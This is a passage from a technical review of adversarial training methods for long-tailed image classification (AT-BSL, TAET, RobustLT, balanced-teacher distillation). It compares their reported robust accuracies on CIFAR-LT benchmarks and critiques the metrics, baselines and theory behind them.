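| Student with RandAugment | 19.30 | 34.9 | 17.2 |
| Student with AutoAugment | 20.08 | 36.4 | 18.0 |

On the rarest classes, AT-BSL trailed the student by 5.5 points in robust accuracy. Adding RandAugment to AT-BSL closed 4.4 points of that gap, and almost all of the gap under AutoAttack. Adding RandAugment to the student slightly lowered its robust accuracy on those classes. The student led by only 0.4 points when both methods used RandAugment, but by 1.6 points when both used AutoAugment. Without augmentation, the student kept a clear advantage in clean accuracy on rare classes.

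On CIFAR-10-LT, the student's results can be compared with those of Yue and colleagues only across separate experiments. With ResNet-18, the student reaches 34.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as their result for AT-BSL with RandAugment. With WideResNet-34-10, it reaches 35.97%, which is 1.2 points below their result with AutoAugment.

### Later tests

Later work offers little independent confirmation. *Taming the Long Tail* describes the balanced-teacher method but leaves it out of its main comparisons, and *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* does not test it.

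*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* includes a rerun at an imbalance ratio of 100, in which the student scored 0.3 points higher than AT-BSL under AutoAttack on all three datasets and 0.6 points higher on the rare classes of CIFAR-100-LT. Each difference is about equal to or smaller than the variation between runs.

The rerun is weak evidence against the method because its results are inconsistent. AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100-LT is 31.2% in one table and 27.3% in another, at the same imbalance ratio. The 31.2% also differs from the average of the per-class accuracies, which is 22.8%. The two would be equal on a balanced test set, so the overall figures may come from an imbalanced one.

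### The limits of repeated images

Repeating an image gives it more weight in the teacher's training but adds no new examples of the class. The CIFAR-10-LT teacher trains on each truck photograph about 750 times over 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the student. Random cropping and flipping vary the copies only slightly.

The method helped least where the rarest classes had the fewest images. Cho and colleagues varied the imbalance ratio on CIFAR-100-LT and measured accuracy on the ten rarest classes under PGD-20:

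| Imbalance ratio | Images in rarest class | Copies of each in the subset | AT-BSL | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

At a ratio of 50, the student's overall accuracy under AutoAttack was still 2.7 points higher than AT-BSL's, so most of the benefit was now in more common classes. At the final checkpoint, the student's clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes was 19.2%, almost the same as REAT's 19.1%. Ten photographs probably contain too little information for a teacher to improve much on balanced softmax.

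### Class difficulty

A balanced subset removes differences in class size but not in class difficulty, a problem Cho and colleagues leave to future work. The balanced teacher may still be weak on cats, birds and deer, as are networks trained on the full balanced dataset. The student would then learn from the teacher's uncertain predictions on those classes.

On CIFAR-10-LT, the student's robust accuracy was 36.9% on trucks and averaged 39.1% on the other nine classes, so trucks may no longer be the weakest class. Cho and colleagues measured no other rare class separately on this dataset. On CIFAR-100-LT, they grouped classes by size and averaged the results within each group, so a class can still have almost no robustness without the averages showing it.

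## Two-stage training and the measurement of rare-class robustness, 2025

Balanced softmax favours classes according to how few training images they have. Cats are fairly common in CIFAR-10-LT, so they get little help even though they are easy to attack. In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed tracking each class's loss during training instead. Their method, Two-Stage Adversarial Equalization Training, first trains a network on clean images, then on attacked images with a loss that pushes the classes towards equal performance. It beat AT-BSL, adversarial training with balanced softmax, by about five points under AutoAttack in their own tests, but trailed it by almost seven in a 2026 rerun. The papers differ too much in their baselines, checkpoints and measures for either result to show which method is better.

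### The case against AT-BSL

Wang and colleagues criticize corrections based on class size for missing classes that are weak for other reasons. In their tests, AT-BSL did worst on the three rarest classes (horses, ships and trucks) and on cats, which are more common.

The second is robust overfitting. AT-BSL's robustness peaked around epoch 25 of 100 and then declined while its clean accuracy kept rising. Other studies confirm this decline, although stopping training early avoids much of it.

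### Clean training first

The first stage lasts 40 epochs and uses ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. Wang and colleagues suspected that a network's limited clean accuracy also limits its robustness, so they raised clean accuracy first. They also wanted to avoid starting with the second stage's loss, because its squared terms can make early training unstable.

The network has almost no robustness at the end of this stage. The second stage runs for 60 epochs, attacking every batch with ten PGD steps and updating the network on the attacked images. The attack maximises plain cross-entropy, so the new loss applies only in the outer step. Putting clean training last would probably fail, because the network could return to patterns that small changes can reverse.

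Starting with a clean stage, instead of using the second-stage loss throughout, raised clean accuracy by 7.2 points and raised balanced robustness under AutoAttack by 1.0 point. The main benefits of the clean stage are therefore clean accuracy and speed.

### The three equalisation losses

Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the loss on attacked images of class $c$, and $\overline{\mathcal{L}}$ its average over the $C$ classes. The second stage minimises

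$$\mathcal{L}_{HEL} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{BCL} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{HDL} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{RCEL},$$

with all three weights set to 0.1. The parts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{BCL} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \mathcal{L}_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{HDL} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c(\mathcal{L}_c-\overline{\mathcal{L}})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{RCEL} = \sum_c\Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}_c}{\sum_j\mathcal{L}_j}\Big)^2 .$$

The balanced cross-class loss (BCL) weights every class equally. If $\mathcal{L}_c$ is an average over the images of class $c$, this is the same as reweighting images by inverse class size. The hierarchical deviation loss (HDL) is the variance of the class losses, so it penalises differences between them.

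The rare class emphasis loss (RCEL) contains no class sizes, despite its name. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{RCEL} = \frac{1}{C}\Big(1+\frac{\mathcal{L}_{HDL}}{\overline{\mathcal{L}}^2}\Big),$$

which is the same variance measured relative to the average. It reaches its minimum whenever all classes have the same loss, even if that loss is high.

Penalising differences has a side effect. The influence of class $c$ on the first two terms is

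$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}\big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{BCL}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{HDL}\big) = \frac{\alpha+2\beta(\mathcal{L}_c-\overline{\mathcal{L}})}{C}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta$, this becomes negative for any class whose loss is more than 0.5 below the average. Training then tries to make the network worse on that class. The following table shows the effect for four invented class losses, with each weight given relative to the weight under BCL alone:

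| Class | Loss | BCL | BCL and HDL | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.31 |
| Car | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Truck | 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 2.02 |
| Cat | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.13 |

As Wang and colleagues intended, cats get the most weight even though they are more common than trucks. But the loss narrows the gap between classes partly by lowering performance on aeroplanes and cars.

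The results of the hyperparameter search are consistent with this analysis. Setting all three weights to 0.1 gave a balanced robustness of 35.2% under PGD-20, and setting them to 0.05 gave 35.0%. The two lowest results, 33.1% and 31.2%, came from the settings where $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, which makes negative weights more likely. In a further ablation, BCL contributed most to accuracy, and HDL and RCEL worked best together.

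### Results on CIFAR-10-LT

The main experiment used ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 10, milder than the usual 50. Every method ran for 100 epochs and was judged on its final network. These are averages of the ten per-class accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 69.00 | 25.69 | 24.28 |
| MART | 58.33 | 30.10 | 26.04 |
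| RoBal | 73.18 | 27.12 | 24.13 |
| REAT | 74.56 | 24.02 | 22.69 |
| AT-BSL | 72.74 | 26.86 | 25.26 |
| TAET | 74.67 | 35.15 | 30.57 |

TAET leads AT-BSL by 8.3 points under PGD-20 but by 5.3 under AutoAttack, so PGD-20 somewhat overstates the lead. At imbalance ratios of 20, 50 and 100, the lead under AutoAttack is 6.4, 5.5 and 4.7 points. At a ratio of 100, TAET's clean accuracy is two points lower than AT-BSL's.

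The same paper also reports results under the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, where TAET scored 57.6% and AT-BSL 15.7%. These figures are not comparable with the others. TAET appears far more robust to CW than to a single FGSM step (39.6%), while AT-BSL appears less robust to CW than to AutoAttack. The paper describes CW as searching for the smallest change, measured over the whole image, that fools the model, so the attack may not have stayed within the 8/255 limit.

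Wang and colleagues also list the five rarest classes separately:

| Class | AT-BSL, clean | TAET, clean | AT-BSL, PGD-20 | TAET, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 58.6 | 56.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Frog | 73.5 | 79.1 | 27.0 | 34.8 |
| Horse | 70.5 | 72.3 | 21.7 | 32.5 |
| Ship | 78.3 | 80.6 | 21.7 | 36.3 |
| Truck | 66.0 | 77.0 | 19.0 | 27.0 |

TAET was more robust on all five, but barely so on dogs.

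The test set seems to have been long-tailed too, because most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 278, 215, 166, 129 and 100, the class sizes that result from reducing a balanced test set to an imbalance ratio of 10. If so, the truck result would mean 27 correct answers against 19, a difference that could be chance. At a ratio of 100, there would be only ten trucks, and each would change the average over the ten classes by one point.

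### Costs

A clean epoch needs far less computation than one with ten attack steps. Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing 40 of the 100 adversarial epochs with clean ones saves about 39% of the computation. They also say that the method nearly halves memory use, but they calculate a saving of 1.5 megabytes, which applies only during the first stage and so doesn't reduce the peak requirement.

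Increasing the number of attack steps in the second stage from 5 to 10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 31.2%. Going from 10 steps to 30 raised it only to 33.2%, while the time per epoch rose from 85 to 208 seconds.

One result in these supplementary tests is almost certainly an error. The network trained with attack steps of 3/255 scored 37.7% under AutoAttack and 36.2% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test.

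### Balanced robustness

Wang and colleagues argue that research on long-tailed robustness has overlooked a basic measure, which they call balanced robustness:

$$\text{balanced robustness} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FN_i}.$$

Here $TP_i$ is the number of attacked test images of class $i$ that the model classifies correctly, and $FN_i$ is the number it misclassifies. Each fraction is the robust accuracy of one class, and the measure averages these accuracies with equal weight.

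If every class has $m$ test images, each denominator is $m$, and the formula becomes the number of correct answers divided by $Cm$, which is ordinary robust accuracy. Most earlier studies used balanced test sets, so the robust accuracy they reported was already balanced robustness. The two measures can differ only when the test set is imbalanced.

The choice of metric made a large difference in the TAET experiments. At an imbalance ratio of 100, AT-BSL had higher plain accuracy under AutoAttack than TAET (47.8% against 45.9%), but TAET had higher balanced robustness (23.0% against 18.3%). If the test set had the same ratio as the training set, aeroplanes made up 40% of it, and plain accuracy mostly measured success on the common classes. Wang and colleagues report only plain accuracy for CIFAR-100-LT, so TAET's lead of 1.2 to 3.5 points there does not establish a gain on rare classes.

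### When measures disagree

Which of two models looks better can depend on the measure used, as this invented example shows. The last two columns give the two models' robust accuracy on each of five classes, in per cent.

| Class | Images in a long-tailed test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Car | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Cat | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Ship | 20 | 20 | 35 |
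| Truck | 10 | 10 | 30 |

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, long-tailed test set | 49.1 | 37.4 |
| Plain accuracy, balanced test set | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| Balanced robustness | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of the four smallest classes | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Rarest class | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Worst class | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Model A has higher balanced robustness because its 20-point lead on aeroplanes outweighs its deficit on the other four classes. Without aeroplanes, Model B scores higher. Model B is three times as robust as Model A on trucks, but it has almost no robustness on cats, which only the worst-class figure shows.

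Balanced robustness prevents classes with many test images from dominating the score, but a one-point gain on aeroplanes still offsets a one-point loss on trucks. Worst-class accuracy prevents this offsetting, but it depends on a single class and is therefore noisier, especially when that class has few test images.

### Competing definitions of the tail

Studies also define the tail differently. In CIFAR-10-LT, Cho and colleagues include only trucks, Wang and colleagues include the five rarest classes, and *Taming the Long Tail* and *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* both include the smallest 80% of classes, which is eight.

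Cho and colleagues report 1.0% tail accuracy under PGD-20 for plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 50, while *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing* reports 13.2%. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of classes. The two papers' figures for balanced softmax, 22.0% and 22.8%, are close only by coincidence.

Dataset names can mislead in the same way. *Taming the Long Tail* uses only the first 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet in its Tiny-ImageNet-LT, whereas Cho and colleagues used all 200. Random guessing is right 5% of the time on the smaller version and 0.5% of the time on the larger one.

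### A weak baseline

The AT-BSL results in the TAET paper are much lower than those reported elsewhere. With ResNet-18 at a ratio of 50, Wang and colleagues measured 19.8% under AutoAttack at the final checkpoint. Cho and colleagues measured 27.5% at the final checkpoint and 32.3% at the best one, and Yue and colleagues measured 27.0% and 31.8%, respectively.

The choice of checkpoint explains only part of this gap, because the other two papers' final results are also more than seven points higher. A long-tailed test set does not explain it either, because averaging by class removes the effect of unequal class sizes, apart from extra noise. TAET's own 25.3% at this ratio is lower than AT-BSL's final result in both of the other papers.

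Evaluating every method at its last epoch may also have favoured TAET, which trains adversarially for 40 fewer epochs and so has less time to overfit. The ablations do not include balanced softmax after the same clean stage, a comparison that would show whether the new loss or the schedule produced the lead.

### Two reruns in 2026

*Taming the Long Tail* retrained TAET and AT-BSL as baselines for a method that varies the perturbation size by class. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.57% for AT-BSL, 28.92% for RoBal, and 27.88% for TAET.

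The two main figures reflect augmentation as well as the losses, because AT-BSL used AutoAugment. Yue and colleagues found that AutoAugment added 4.4 points to AT-BSL on a similar network. Subtracting this would leave AT-BSL at about 30.2%, still 2.3 points ahead. This is a rough estimate across separate experiments, but it suggests that augmentation accounts for most of the 6.7-point gap.

The rerun also covered other imbalance ratios under PGD-20. "Tail" is again the smallest 80% of classes.

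| Method | Ratio 10, all | Ratio 10, tail | Ratio 100, all | Ratio 100, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 35.1 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 10.9 |
| REAT | 36.6 | 27.6 | 26.3 | 14.3 |
| RoBal | 39.8 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 18.5 |
| TAET | 42.4 | 37.6 | 27.8 | 20.3 |
| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | 46.4 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 26.4 |

Apart from AT-BSL, TAET had the highest tail accuracy at both ratios. At a ratio of 10, its tail accuracy was more than seven points above RoBal's.

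*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing* mentions no extra augmentation for balanced softmax, so its comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training methods. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD-20 over all classes and over the smallest 80% of classes. The imbalance ratio is 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, balanced softmax | ResNet-18, TAET | WideResNet, balanced softmax | WideResNet, TAET |
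|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 31.98 / 22.75 | 33.32 / 26.12 | 30.64 / 19.09 | 34.51 / 25.25 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 18.10 / 17.10 | 17.36 / 15.94 | 20.11 / 18.84 | 19.07 / 17.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT | 13.08 / 11.41 | 12.04 / 10.29 | 14.71 / 12.17 | 13.16 / 10.87 |

TAET performed better on CIFAR-10-LT, particularly on the rarer classes, and worse on the two datasets with more classes. The balanced softmax figures for WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet-LT are identical to those of another method in the same paper, so they may be a copying error, but the ResNet-18 results show the same pattern.

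TAET's lead on CIFAR-10-LT is also uncertain, because this rerun did not test TAET under AutoAttack. In the original experiments, its lead over AT-BSL was about three points smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. A similar drop in the rerun would erase the lead with ResNet-18 and most of it with WideResNet.

Small batches may explain why TAET does worse with more classes. The method probably computes class losses within each batch of 128 images, and the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT averages only one image in every three batches. The variance terms would then depend largely on which images happen to be in the batch. Balanced softmax avoids this problem because it calculates its correction from class sizes over the whole training set.

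### Medical images, larger images and transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from balanced datasets that researchers trimmed by formula. The main exception is a test by Wang and colleagues on DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories. The imbalance is natural, with a ratio of 58.7. These are the balanced results:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
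|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 18.89 | 12.48 | 10.50 |
| MART | 18.37 | 16.59 | 15.09 |
| AT-BSL | 48.55 | 27.85 | 21.04 |
| TAET | 48.42 | 29.26 | 21.74 |

Random guessing would give 14.3%, so TRADES and MART learned very little about most categories. AT-BSL and TAET did much better, which suggests that correcting for imbalance also matters on natural data. The two differ by only 0.7 points under AutoAttack. If the rarest category had 20 test images, one image would change balanced robustness by that much. Results on the two rarest categories varied widely for every method, and Wang and colleagues concede that TAET may still give such classes too little weight.

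*SORA* (2026) includes another naturally imbalanced medical dataset, PathMNIST, which has 89,996 training images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. However, the paper is about making adversarial training faster, not protecting rare classes.

Tests on transformers, rather than the ResNets used in most of this work, are also scarce. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 from scratch on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10. AT-BSL scored exactly 10% with and without attacks, which is no better than guessing, while TAET reached 22.7% on clean images and 14.7% under AutoAttack. TAET's clean stage evidently helped training to start, but neither network is accurate enough to use.

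Pretraining helps much more, but in *Taming the Long Tail* a pretrained transformer, DeiT-S, still scored below ResNet-18 when both were trained with AT-BSL at an imbalance ratio of 50. DeiT-S reached 58.3% on clean images and 33.5% under PGD-20, compared with 72.9% and 38.4% for ResNet-18. On 20 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk and the data cut to the same ratio, DeiT-S scored 16.3% under PGD-20 and WideResNet-28-10 scored 22.6%. The 2021 trial of RoBal on ImageNet-LT used larger images but also relied on PGD.

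## Larger training perturbations for rarer classes, 2026

The methods described so far use the same perturbation budget for every class, usually 8/255, and correct for imbalance in other parts of training. *Taming the Long Tail*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, sets the training budget by class size, so rare classes train against larger perturbations than common ones. Testing still uses 8/255 for every class. The method is called RobustLT in the full paper and RAIL (Rebalanced Adversarial Intensity for Long-Tailed Data) in the conference abstract.

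Adding RobustLT to AT-BSL raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT from 34.57% to 37.49%. The two most common classes became less robust, and a smaller network gained much less.

### How the budget moves the boundary

Suppose a network tends to mistake trucks for aeroplanes. An attack with a larger budget pushes training images of trucks further towards the aeroplanes, often across the decision boundary. To classify these images correctly, the network has to move the boundary away from the trucks. A smaller budget for aeroplanes weakens the pressure to move it back, because attacked aeroplanes stay further inside their own region. At test time, an attack of 8/255 then has to push a truck image further to cross the boundary.

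Unlike the class weights that Li and colleagues put into REAT's inner loss, a different budget changes the attacked image itself.

### The skewed objective

Let $R(h,y_i)$ be the robust risk of class $y_i$, meaning the expected loss of model $h$ on attacked images of that class. Let $P$ be the long-tailed training distribution, $\bar P$ the balanced one, $C$ the number of classes and $y_1$ the most common class. *Taming the Long Tail* gives the difference between the risk that matters on a balanced test set and the risk that training minimises:

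$$R(h,\bar P) - R(h,P) = \sum_{i=2}^{C}\Big(\frac{1}{C}-P(y_i)\Big)\big(R(h,y_i)-R(h,y_1)\big).$$

For the example used earlier to check REAT's bound, with a 5-to-1 mix and error rates of 10% and 60%, the formula gives $(1/2-1/6)\times 0.5$, or 16.7 points.

The equation is exact, but a small total does not guarantee equal robustness across classes. In CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, the factor in the first brackets is 0.093 for trucks and −0.131 for cars, which make up 23% of the training set. A network that is less robust on cars than on aeroplanes therefore has a smaller skew than one that is equally robust on both.

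### Changing adversarial distributions

The attacked images also change during training as the model changes. Let $h_t$ be the model after iteration $t$ of $T$, and $P_t$ the distribution of images attacked against it. If the classifier and the loss change smoothly enough with the image, then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(h_T) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,R(h_t,P_{t-1}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s\le t} r_s\Big)D(P_t,P_{t-1}).$$

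$R(h_t,P_{t-1})$ is the model's loss on attacks computed against its predecessor. $D$ grows with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. The weights $r_t$ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to $T$.

*Taming the Long Tail* concludes that training should limit changes in the attacked images, especially early on, when the model changes fastest. Only the experiments support limiting early changes, because putting all the weight on the last iteration removes those changes from the bound. The bound then depends only on the final model's loss and the final change.

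### The two-class result

The paper uses a model with two classes and normally distributed features to work out how budgets should differ between classes. The common class has $K$ examples for every one in the rare class. Robust features have a mean of $\pm\mu_1$, with the sign determined by the class, and non-robust features have a smaller mean of $\pm\mu_2$. The test budget lies between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, so an attack can flip the sign of a non-robust feature's mean but not a robust one's. The 2025 analysis by Cho and colleagues had no non-robust features and used a single budget.

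The classifier is linear, with non-negative weights $w$. If both training budgets lie between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, training shifts weight from fragile to sturdy features, which makes the classifier more robust. Balance between the classes depends on the bias, the constant that the classifier adds to its score. The best bias is zero, and both classes are equally robust, when

$$(A-\epsilon_{\text{common}})^2-(A-\epsilon_{\text{rare}})^2=\frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{\|w\|_1^2}.$$

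Here $A$ is the weighted average of the feature means, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights. The right-hand side is positive whenever $K>1$, so the rare class needs the larger budget.

*Taming the Long Tail* summarises the result as a budget gap proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$. However, the derivation only shows that the gap cannot exceed

$$\epsilon_{\text{rare}}-\epsilon_{\text{common}}\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\|w\|_1}\sqrt{\log K}.$$

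The exact gap grows faster than $\sqrt{\log K}$. The example uses 16 equally weighted sturdy features with $\mu_1=1$ and $\sigma=1$, and a common-class budget of 0.2. The last column assumes a gap proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$ and matches the exact answer at a ratio of 50.

| Imbalance ratio $K$ | Exact rare-class budget | Budget under the $\sqrt{\log K}$ rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
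| 10 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The rule gives moderately rare classes larger perturbation budgets than the model implies. According to the paper's appendix, the $\sqrt{\log K}$ form is not universal, and the main lesson is to give rarer classes larger budgets.

A balancing pair of budgets may not exist at all. It requires

$$A-\mu_2>\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}}{\|w\|_1},$$

which the paper's theorem on combining robustness and balance takes for granted. The two-feature example used earlier to explain the weakness of rare classes, with a ratio of five, has no solution even if the common class trains without any perturbation.

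### Budgets combined with balanced softmax

In the two-class model, class-specific budgets correct the same bias as balanced softmax, so using both corrects it twice. These are the errors in the 16-feature example at a ratio of 50, under a test budget of 0.4:

| Training | Rare-class error | Common-class error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets of 0.4 | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| Budgets of 0.61 and 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
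| Equal budgets, balanced softmax | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Budgets of 0.61 and 0.2, balanced softmax | 0.06% | 5.7% |

The model therefore predicts that adding RobustLT to AT-BSL would make the common class the weak one. The paper's experiments did not show this, so the theory does not explain the results of the method's most useful combination.

### The budget formula

For a class $y$ with imbalance ratio $K_y = P(y_1)/P(y)$, RobustLT sets the training budget to

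$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\,\epsilon .$$

The setting $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which gives every class the usual budget $\epsilon$, to 1, which gives the largest class no perturbation. The denominator keeps the average budget over all training images at $\epsilon$.

For CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, the denominator is about 0.652, and $\sqrt{\log 50}$ is 1.978. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\alpha=0.5$, aeroplanes train at 4/255 and trucks at $(0.5+0.5\times1.978/0.652)\times 8/255$, or about 16/255. The main CIFAR-10-LT experiments used a milder $\alpha$ of 0.3. The table gives budgets in units of 1/255:

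| Class | Training images | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 5,000 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Car | 3,237 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Bird | 2,096 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Cat | 1,357 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Deer | 879 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Dog | 569 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Frog | 368 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Horse | 238 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Ship | 154 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Truck | 100 | 16.1 | 12.9 |

Only aeroplanes get less than the usual budget. They make up 36% of the images, so a modest reduction for them offsets increases in eight other classes. Averaged over classes instead of images, the budget is 10.3/255 at $\alpha=0.3$ and 11.8/255 at $\alpha=0.5$. A network trained with a uniform budget of about 10/255 would be a useful control, since part of the gain could come from stronger attacks in general.

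The formula uses only class size, as balanced softmax does. Cats therefore get a smaller perturbation budget than the rarer ships and trucks, although cats are among the least robust classes even in balanced data.

### Does 16/255 fit the theory?

The two-class model requires every training budget to lie between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$. At $\alpha=0.5$, this means a 4/255 attack must be large enough to reverse fragile features and a 16/255 attack must be too small to reverse sturdy ones. Real images probably contain features of many strengths, with no clear gap between two kinds, so the theory does not determine whether 16/255 is too large.

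In experiments with AT-BSL, robust accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and then fell. *Taming the Long Tail* attributes the fall to perturbation budgets beyond the theory's limit. But a larger $\alpha$ also weakens the training attack on aeroplanes. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the largest value tested, the budget is 17.8/255 for trucks and only 3.2/255 for aeroplanes, so the fall could come from budgets that are too large for rare classes or too small for common ones.

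### A long warm-up

RobustLT also raises every budget gradually. In epoch $t$ of $T$, class $y$ trains with

$$\epsilon_y^{(t)}=\min\Big\{\frac{t-1}{\beta T},\,1\Big\}\,\epsilon_y .$$

The setting $\beta$ is the fraction of training spent on warm-up. In a run of 100 epochs with $\beta=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the first epoch uses clean images. By epoch 41, the budget is 2.8/255 for aeroplanes and 6.4/255 for trucks, and the budgets reach full size in epoch 81. PGD's step size grows in proportion to the budget, so the number of attack steps, and hence the computation per epoch, stays the same.

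Warm-ups on balanced data usually take at most 20% of training and have little effect. RobustLT's long warm-up is closer to TAET's clean first stage. This warm-up also conflicts with the theory's lower limit on the perturbation budget, because the early budgets are too small to reverse fragile features.

### Results with six base methods

*Taming the Long Tail* added RobustLT to six methods on WideResNet-28-10 and averaged the results over three randomly drawn versions of each dataset. The AutoAttack column covers all classes of CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. The other columns give PGD-20 accuracy at ratios of 10 and 100 for the tail, defined here as the smallest 80% of classes, and for the other two classes, aeroplanes and cars. The average for those two is calculated from the overall and tail figures. Each cell gives percentage accuracy first without and then with RobustLT.

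| Base method | AutoAttack, all | Tail, ratio 10 | Two largest, ratio 10 | Tail, ratio 100 | Two largest, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 26.15 → 27.49 | 24.5 → 28.1 | 77.6 → 73.2 | 10.9 → 13.7 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| AWP | 27.50 → 27.59 | 26.1 → 27.7 | 79.6 → 75.2 | 11.7 → 13.0 | 83.9 → 80.4 |
| RoBal | 28.92 → 31.03 | 30.3 → 36.8 | 78.0 → 64.6 | 18.5 → 26.9 | 71.3 → 65.4 |
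| REAT | 27.11 → 29.98 | 27.6 → 32.2 | 72.6 → 68.6 | 14.3 → 21.2 | 74.1 → 68.2 |
| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | 34.57 → 37.49 | 39.9 → 44.4 | 72.7 → 66.6 | 26.4 → 32.3 | 69.1 → 67.1 |
| TAET | 27.88 → 29.64 | 37.6 → 39.8 | 61.7 → 53.6 | 20.3 → 24.5 | 57.8 → 55.0 |

Tail accuracy rose in every case. The gain under AutoAttack is clear for most methods but absent for AWP, where the 0.09-point difference is well below the standard deviation of about 0.4. AWP's clean accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same comparison, so it misclassified almost all of the extra correctly classified images once they were attacked.

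RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL, the three methods with balanced softmax, gained the most on tail classes. This contradicts the two-class model, in which balanced softmax leaves nothing for the perturbation budgets to correct. Even with balanced softmax, aeroplanes and cars were still far more robust than the other classes, so a further shift towards the rare classes could still help. A stronger frequency correction might not have had the same effect, since Yue and colleagues found that strengthening balanced softmax beyond the correction derived from Bayes' rule lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT. Larger perturbations may also help the network learn more robust features of rare classes, which changing the scores cannot do.

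PGD overstates the gain. For AT-BSL at an imbalance ratio of 50, overall accuracy rose by 4.1 points under PGD-20 but by 2.9 under AutoAttack. Tail-class accuracy rose by 7.4 points under PGD-20 (from 28.6% to 36.0%) and by 5.9 under AutoAttack (from 24.8% to 30.7%).

Protection against robust overfitting could explain part of the improvement. The long warm-up leaves only the last fifth of training at full strength, so the network has less time to overfit to strong attacks. The 34.57% baseline is close to the 35.11% that Yue and colleagues measured at the last checkpoint with a similar network, and RobustLT's 37.49% is close to the 37.15% of their best checkpoint. Early stopping might therefore give much of the same overall gain.

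### The cost to common classes

Using smaller perturbation budgets for aeroplanes made the largest classes less robust in all 12 comparisons at imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. RoBal lost the most, 13.5 points on aeroplanes and cars at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 50, AT-BSL lost about nine points on these two classes under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

For TAET at an imbalance ratio of 10, the two largest classes, aeroplanes and cars, lost 8.0 points and the other eight gained 2.3 on average, so overall accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. For AT-BSL at a ratio of 100, the two largest lost 2.0 points and the others gained 5.9. Aeroplanes and cars remained more robust than the tail average in every case, so the method narrowed the gap between classes without reversing it.

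Clean accuracy usually rose, probably because the warm-up trains the network on nearly clean images for a long time. But at a ratio of 100, it fell by 1.5 points for AT-BSL and 0.7 for RoBal.

### Unusually low baselines on CIFAR-100-LT

On CIFAR-100-LT, the reported gain was much larger at an imbalance ratio of 10 than at either 5 or 50. The table gives the change in tail accuracy under PGD, in percentage points, from *Taming the Long Tail*:

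| Base method | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | +1.6 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| RoBal | +1.1 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
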